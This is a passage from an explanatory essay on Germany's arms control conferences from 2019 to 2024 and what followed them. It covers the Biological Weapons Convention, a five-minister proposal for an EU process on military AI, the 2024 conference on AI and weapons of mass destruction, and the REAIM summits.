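At the Biological Weapons Convention's expert meetings in the summer of 2019 and its annual meeting that December, German diplomats argued for a scientific advisory mechanism that would assess new biotechnology continuously and independently of politics. The German government wrote that the Berlin conference had prompted this effort. It also announced a national forum on biological weapons, where scientists, companies and officials would discuss research that could serve both peaceful and military ends. Of the follow-up plans, this forum most closely matches the declaration's call for dialogue with researchers and industry.

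Other German work on biological threats predated the conference. The Foreign Office had been running a biosecurity programme since 2013, with about 45 million euros up to 2019, to help other countries guard against dangerous pathogens. Since 2017 it had also been paying to strengthen a network of laboratories that the UN secretary-general could use to investigate a suspected biological attack. Germany had also been funding work on the SIPRI study since 2018. The convention's members had discussed better ways of reviewing new science before Maas took up the idea.

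In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to work towards setting up a mechanism for reviewing scientific and technological developments. They gave the task to a working group, which was also to consider compliance, verification and other ways of strengthening the convention. The group was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. This brought the members closer to what Maas had proposed, but they had not set up the mechanism by the end of 2025. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

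## The later conferences and the proposal to the European Union

The German government reported that the 2019 conference had produced a standing series of workshops, in addition to the Missile Dialogue Initiative and the forum on biological weapons. Officials, scientists, companies and civil society groups were to develop concepts for future arms control instruments at these workshops. According to the Security and Human Rights Monitor, Maas had argued in Berlin that "a new start can only succeed if we work side by side", and had listed partners ranging from members of parliament to industry.

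One of the hard problems the conference had raised for these groups was how to check weapons with increasingly autonomous functions. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. But two armed drones can look identical even if only one needs a person's approval to fire, and a software update could remove that requirement after the inspectors have left.

The workshops fit the declaration's call for more dialogue with researchers and industry, but they were about arms control instruments rather than the ethical standards the ministers had wanted to encourage. A company can adopt ethical standards on its own, while arms control instruments work only if governments agree to them.

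The Foreign Office also invited a students' forum, the Tönissteiner Studierendenforum, to contribute. According to the forum's *Youth Rethinking Arms Control*, its members had been working on autonomous weapons, hypersonic gliders, biological warfare, space and cyberspace since October 2019, and they planned online seminars for 2021 and 2022.

The German government wrote that the country's scientific expertise on arms control and verification had declined sharply since the Cold War. From 2019 the Foreign Office gave IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute, up to 1 million euros a year for a four-year project, which hired eight researchers. It also paid about 60% of the cost of a programme for four doctoral students in Frankfurt. The government justified this spending by the shortage of experts rather than by the conference, but IFSH later ran one of the workshops in 2020.

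The ideas that became public appeared around the time of the second conference, in November 2020, and came largely from research institutes. SIPRI published two reports on artificial intelligence (AI) shortly beforehand and contributed to a conference reader. One of the reports, *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues, 2020), considered whether the EU could lead in developing best practice. The ministers centred their proposal on a similar idea.

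### The online conference of November 2020

The ministers spoke on 6 November 2020, while Germany held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Maas called the conference "hybrid" and gave his speech from home, where he was in quarantine after contact with someone who had COVID-19. But the German government's annual disarmament report, *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2020* (2021), describes the event as purely virtual. The conference had 1,000 registered participants, more than twice the attendance in 2019, although registering for an online event is easier than travelling to Berlin.

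The main subjects were AI, hypersonic weapons and cyberspace, with a focus on what the EU could do about them. The government's summary did not mention biotechnology, which had been one of the four subjects in 2019. Participants split into four working groups, on military AI, confidence-building in cyberspace and outer space, new technologies for verification, and the role of industry, science and civil society in arms control.

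SIPRI ran the session on AI, which more than 200 people attended. They discussed how far familiar arms control tools could deal with the humanitarian and strategic risks of military AI, and what newer approaches could add by promoting responsible development and use. The speakers included the chair of the CCW's expert group and representatives of NATO, the Red Cross, the aircraft maker Airbus and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons.

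The session on verification produced more specific ideas. Graef and Kütt, in *International Conference of the German Federal Foreign Office*, describe three tools that their group discussed:

- Commercial satellite images could help check whether states are complying with an agreement. A country without spy satellites could, for example, buy pictures of a suspected missile base.
- Crowd-sourcing could make up for a shortage of analysts, for example by having volunteers search a large number of images for signs of construction.
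- Open-source software could build trust between rivals, because each side can read the code of a shared monitoring tool and look for hidden functions.

These tools would be useful for treaties on things that people can see and count, but less useful for autonomous weapons. A satellite image cannot show whether a drone's software requires a person's approval, and a government is unlikely to publish its weapons' code for others to check.

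### What the five ministers proposed

The foreign ministers of the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden opened the conference and adopted a new political declaration. According to the German government, they used it to propose that the EU start a "strategic process" to ensure that armed forces handle new technologies responsibly.

Maas said in his speech that the process could assess how EU policies might contribute to security as technology changes. He wanted it to lead to "a common European understanding of future conflict" and called it a first step towards a stronger European role in arms control.

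The proposal was more focused than the 2019 declaration. The three ministers had not said who should build a shared understanding of future warfare, whereas the five gave a similar task to the EU. Outsiders could then ask whether the EU had started such a process, but they could not judge whether it was late, because Maas mentioned no deadline. He also did not say which EU institution should be in charge.

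The new proposal was also narrower. The 2019 declaration had dealt with Russia and with worldwide treaties, but an EU process would not include Russia, China or the United States. Maas hoped that Europe could "lead by example", and argued that its military capacities, industry and experience with regulation would let it shape standards for the military use of new technologies.

His point about regulation is weaker for weapons than for ordinary products. Foreign companies often follow EU rules because they want to sell to European customers, but a Chinese or Russian arms maker supplying its own country's army has no such reason. European standards could still matter to allies that buy weapons from Europe or fight alongside European forces. Within the EU, the proposal lacked an important backer because France, which was Germany's partner in the Geneva talks and is the EU's only nuclear power,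 was not among the five.

It was also unclear how much the proposal had to do with arms control. In one passage of its annual report, the German government wrote that the process should serve to develop new arms control instruments. In another, it described the aim as responsible military use, as Maas also did. These aims can lead to very different policies. Suppose an army uses AI to pick out possible targets in drone footage. A policy of responsible use might require the army to test the software, train its operators and record who approved each strike, but the army could still acquire as many of the systems as it liked. An arms control agreement might require it to limit the number of systems or to give rivals information about them.

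### What the EU did with the proposal

The EU was in a weak position to act on the idea. Santopinto, in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, notes that the EU formally has no competence in military AI. Defence is mainly a matter for national governments, so the five countries needed to persuade the other members as well as the EU's institutions. Germany's presidency of the Council gave them a good platform, but it ended eight weeks after the conference.

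The EU sent its special envoy for disarmament to the conference. The Council of the European Union's annual report on the EU's strategy against weapons of mass destruction, *Jahresbericht über den Stand der Umsetzung der Strategie der Europäischen Union* (2021), lists the conference among the meetings at which the envoy's service represented the EU. Attendance is weak evidence of support, since the same list includes a NATO conference and several G7 meetings.

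The five-country proposal may have contributed to the Strategic Compass, the EU's plan for its security and defence policy, which member states adopted in March 2022. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Heiko Maas on the adoption of the Annual Disarmament Report* (2021), Maas said in April 2021 that Germany had pushed forward its initiative on arms control and new technologies and had "provided input for a Strategic Compass at EU level". He did not say whether this input included the proposal. If it did, the five countries would have been contributing to an existing project rather than launching a process of their own, because the EU had begun work on the Compass before the November conference.

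It is therefore uncertain whether the strategic process ever began. The German government wrote at one point in its annual report that Maas and his four colleagues had "initiated" the process, but its fuller account describes only a joint proposal to set one up.

Finabel (2026), a Brussels organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies, reported that by January 2026 there was still no binding legislation on the use of AI in conflict, either in the EU or internationally. The EU's AI Act, its main law on the technology, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The ministers had asked for a process, not a law, so the lack of legislation does not prove that their 2020 proposal failed. But Finabel was still urging the EU to regulate military AI effectively and to champion regulation internationally, which is close to the role the five ministers had wanted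 the EU to take more than five years earlier.

### The 2024 conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction

Germany had planned to continue the conference series in 2021, with a focus on new technologies and nuclear weapons. But the German Federal Foreign Office's *Rethinking Arms Control* (2024) counts the meeting held in Berlin on 28 June 2024 as the third in the series, so the ministry does not count any event held in 2021 as a full conference.

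The one-day conference in 2024 dealt with the effects of AI on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It was much smaller than the one in 2020. IFSH, whose researcher Anja Dahlmann moderated the discussion on nuclear weapons, reported that around 190 experts from diplomacy, science, think tanks and industry attended. A few weeks later, Germany (2024) told the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning them, that there had been up to 160.

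One of the papers written for the conference, the European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024), argued that AI could speed up the development and manufacture of such weapons and help people who do not know how to produce fissile material or toxic substances. Another worry was that AI itself spreads easily because it is intangible, a concern Maas had raised about computer code in 2019. Inspectors can visit a chemical factory and account for its stocks, but they have no comparable way to account for every copy of an AI model that could help someone make a poison.

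By then the conference series had become better known than the declaration. Germany called the series "well-established" in its 2024 statement. Already in 2020, when Maas listed what had been achieved since the first conference, he mentioned the missile initiative, the guiding principles on autonomous weapons and the EU's cyber sanctions, but not the text he had issued with Blok and Wallström. The German government's account of the series in its report for 2020 also mentions the 2019 conference but not the declaration. The five ministers widened the group of countries and took up one of the old themes, but their own declaration made a new proposal. It is unclear whether anyone returned to the 2019 text at the 2024 conference.

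### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands, which had taken part in both Berlin declarations, hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2023. The second took place in Seoul in 2024 and drew some 2,000 officials and experts. There, 61 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on how armed forces should develop and use AI, according to *Global powers are grappling with 'responsible' use of military AI*, an article on the Swedish blog johansen.se. Another 30 countries, including China, sent a government representative but did not endorse it.

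The summits have involved far more governments than the five-country proposal, including some outside Europe. But the Seoul result shows that a major military power may not support even a text on responsible use, which is also less demanding than a ban.

The Dutch government remained closely involved. In September 2025 GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI, published its recommendations in *Responsible by Design* (2025), with a foreword by the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence. The commission covered the opportunities of military AI as well as its risks and governance.

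The summits have more in common with the 2020 proposal, which was also about the responsible military use of new technologies. The Dutch government had a part in both, so the proposal could plausibly have had some influence on the summits. But "responsible" use was already a common theme in research on military AI by 2020, as the titles of SIPRI's two reports show, so the Dutch could have adopted it without the Berlin conferences.
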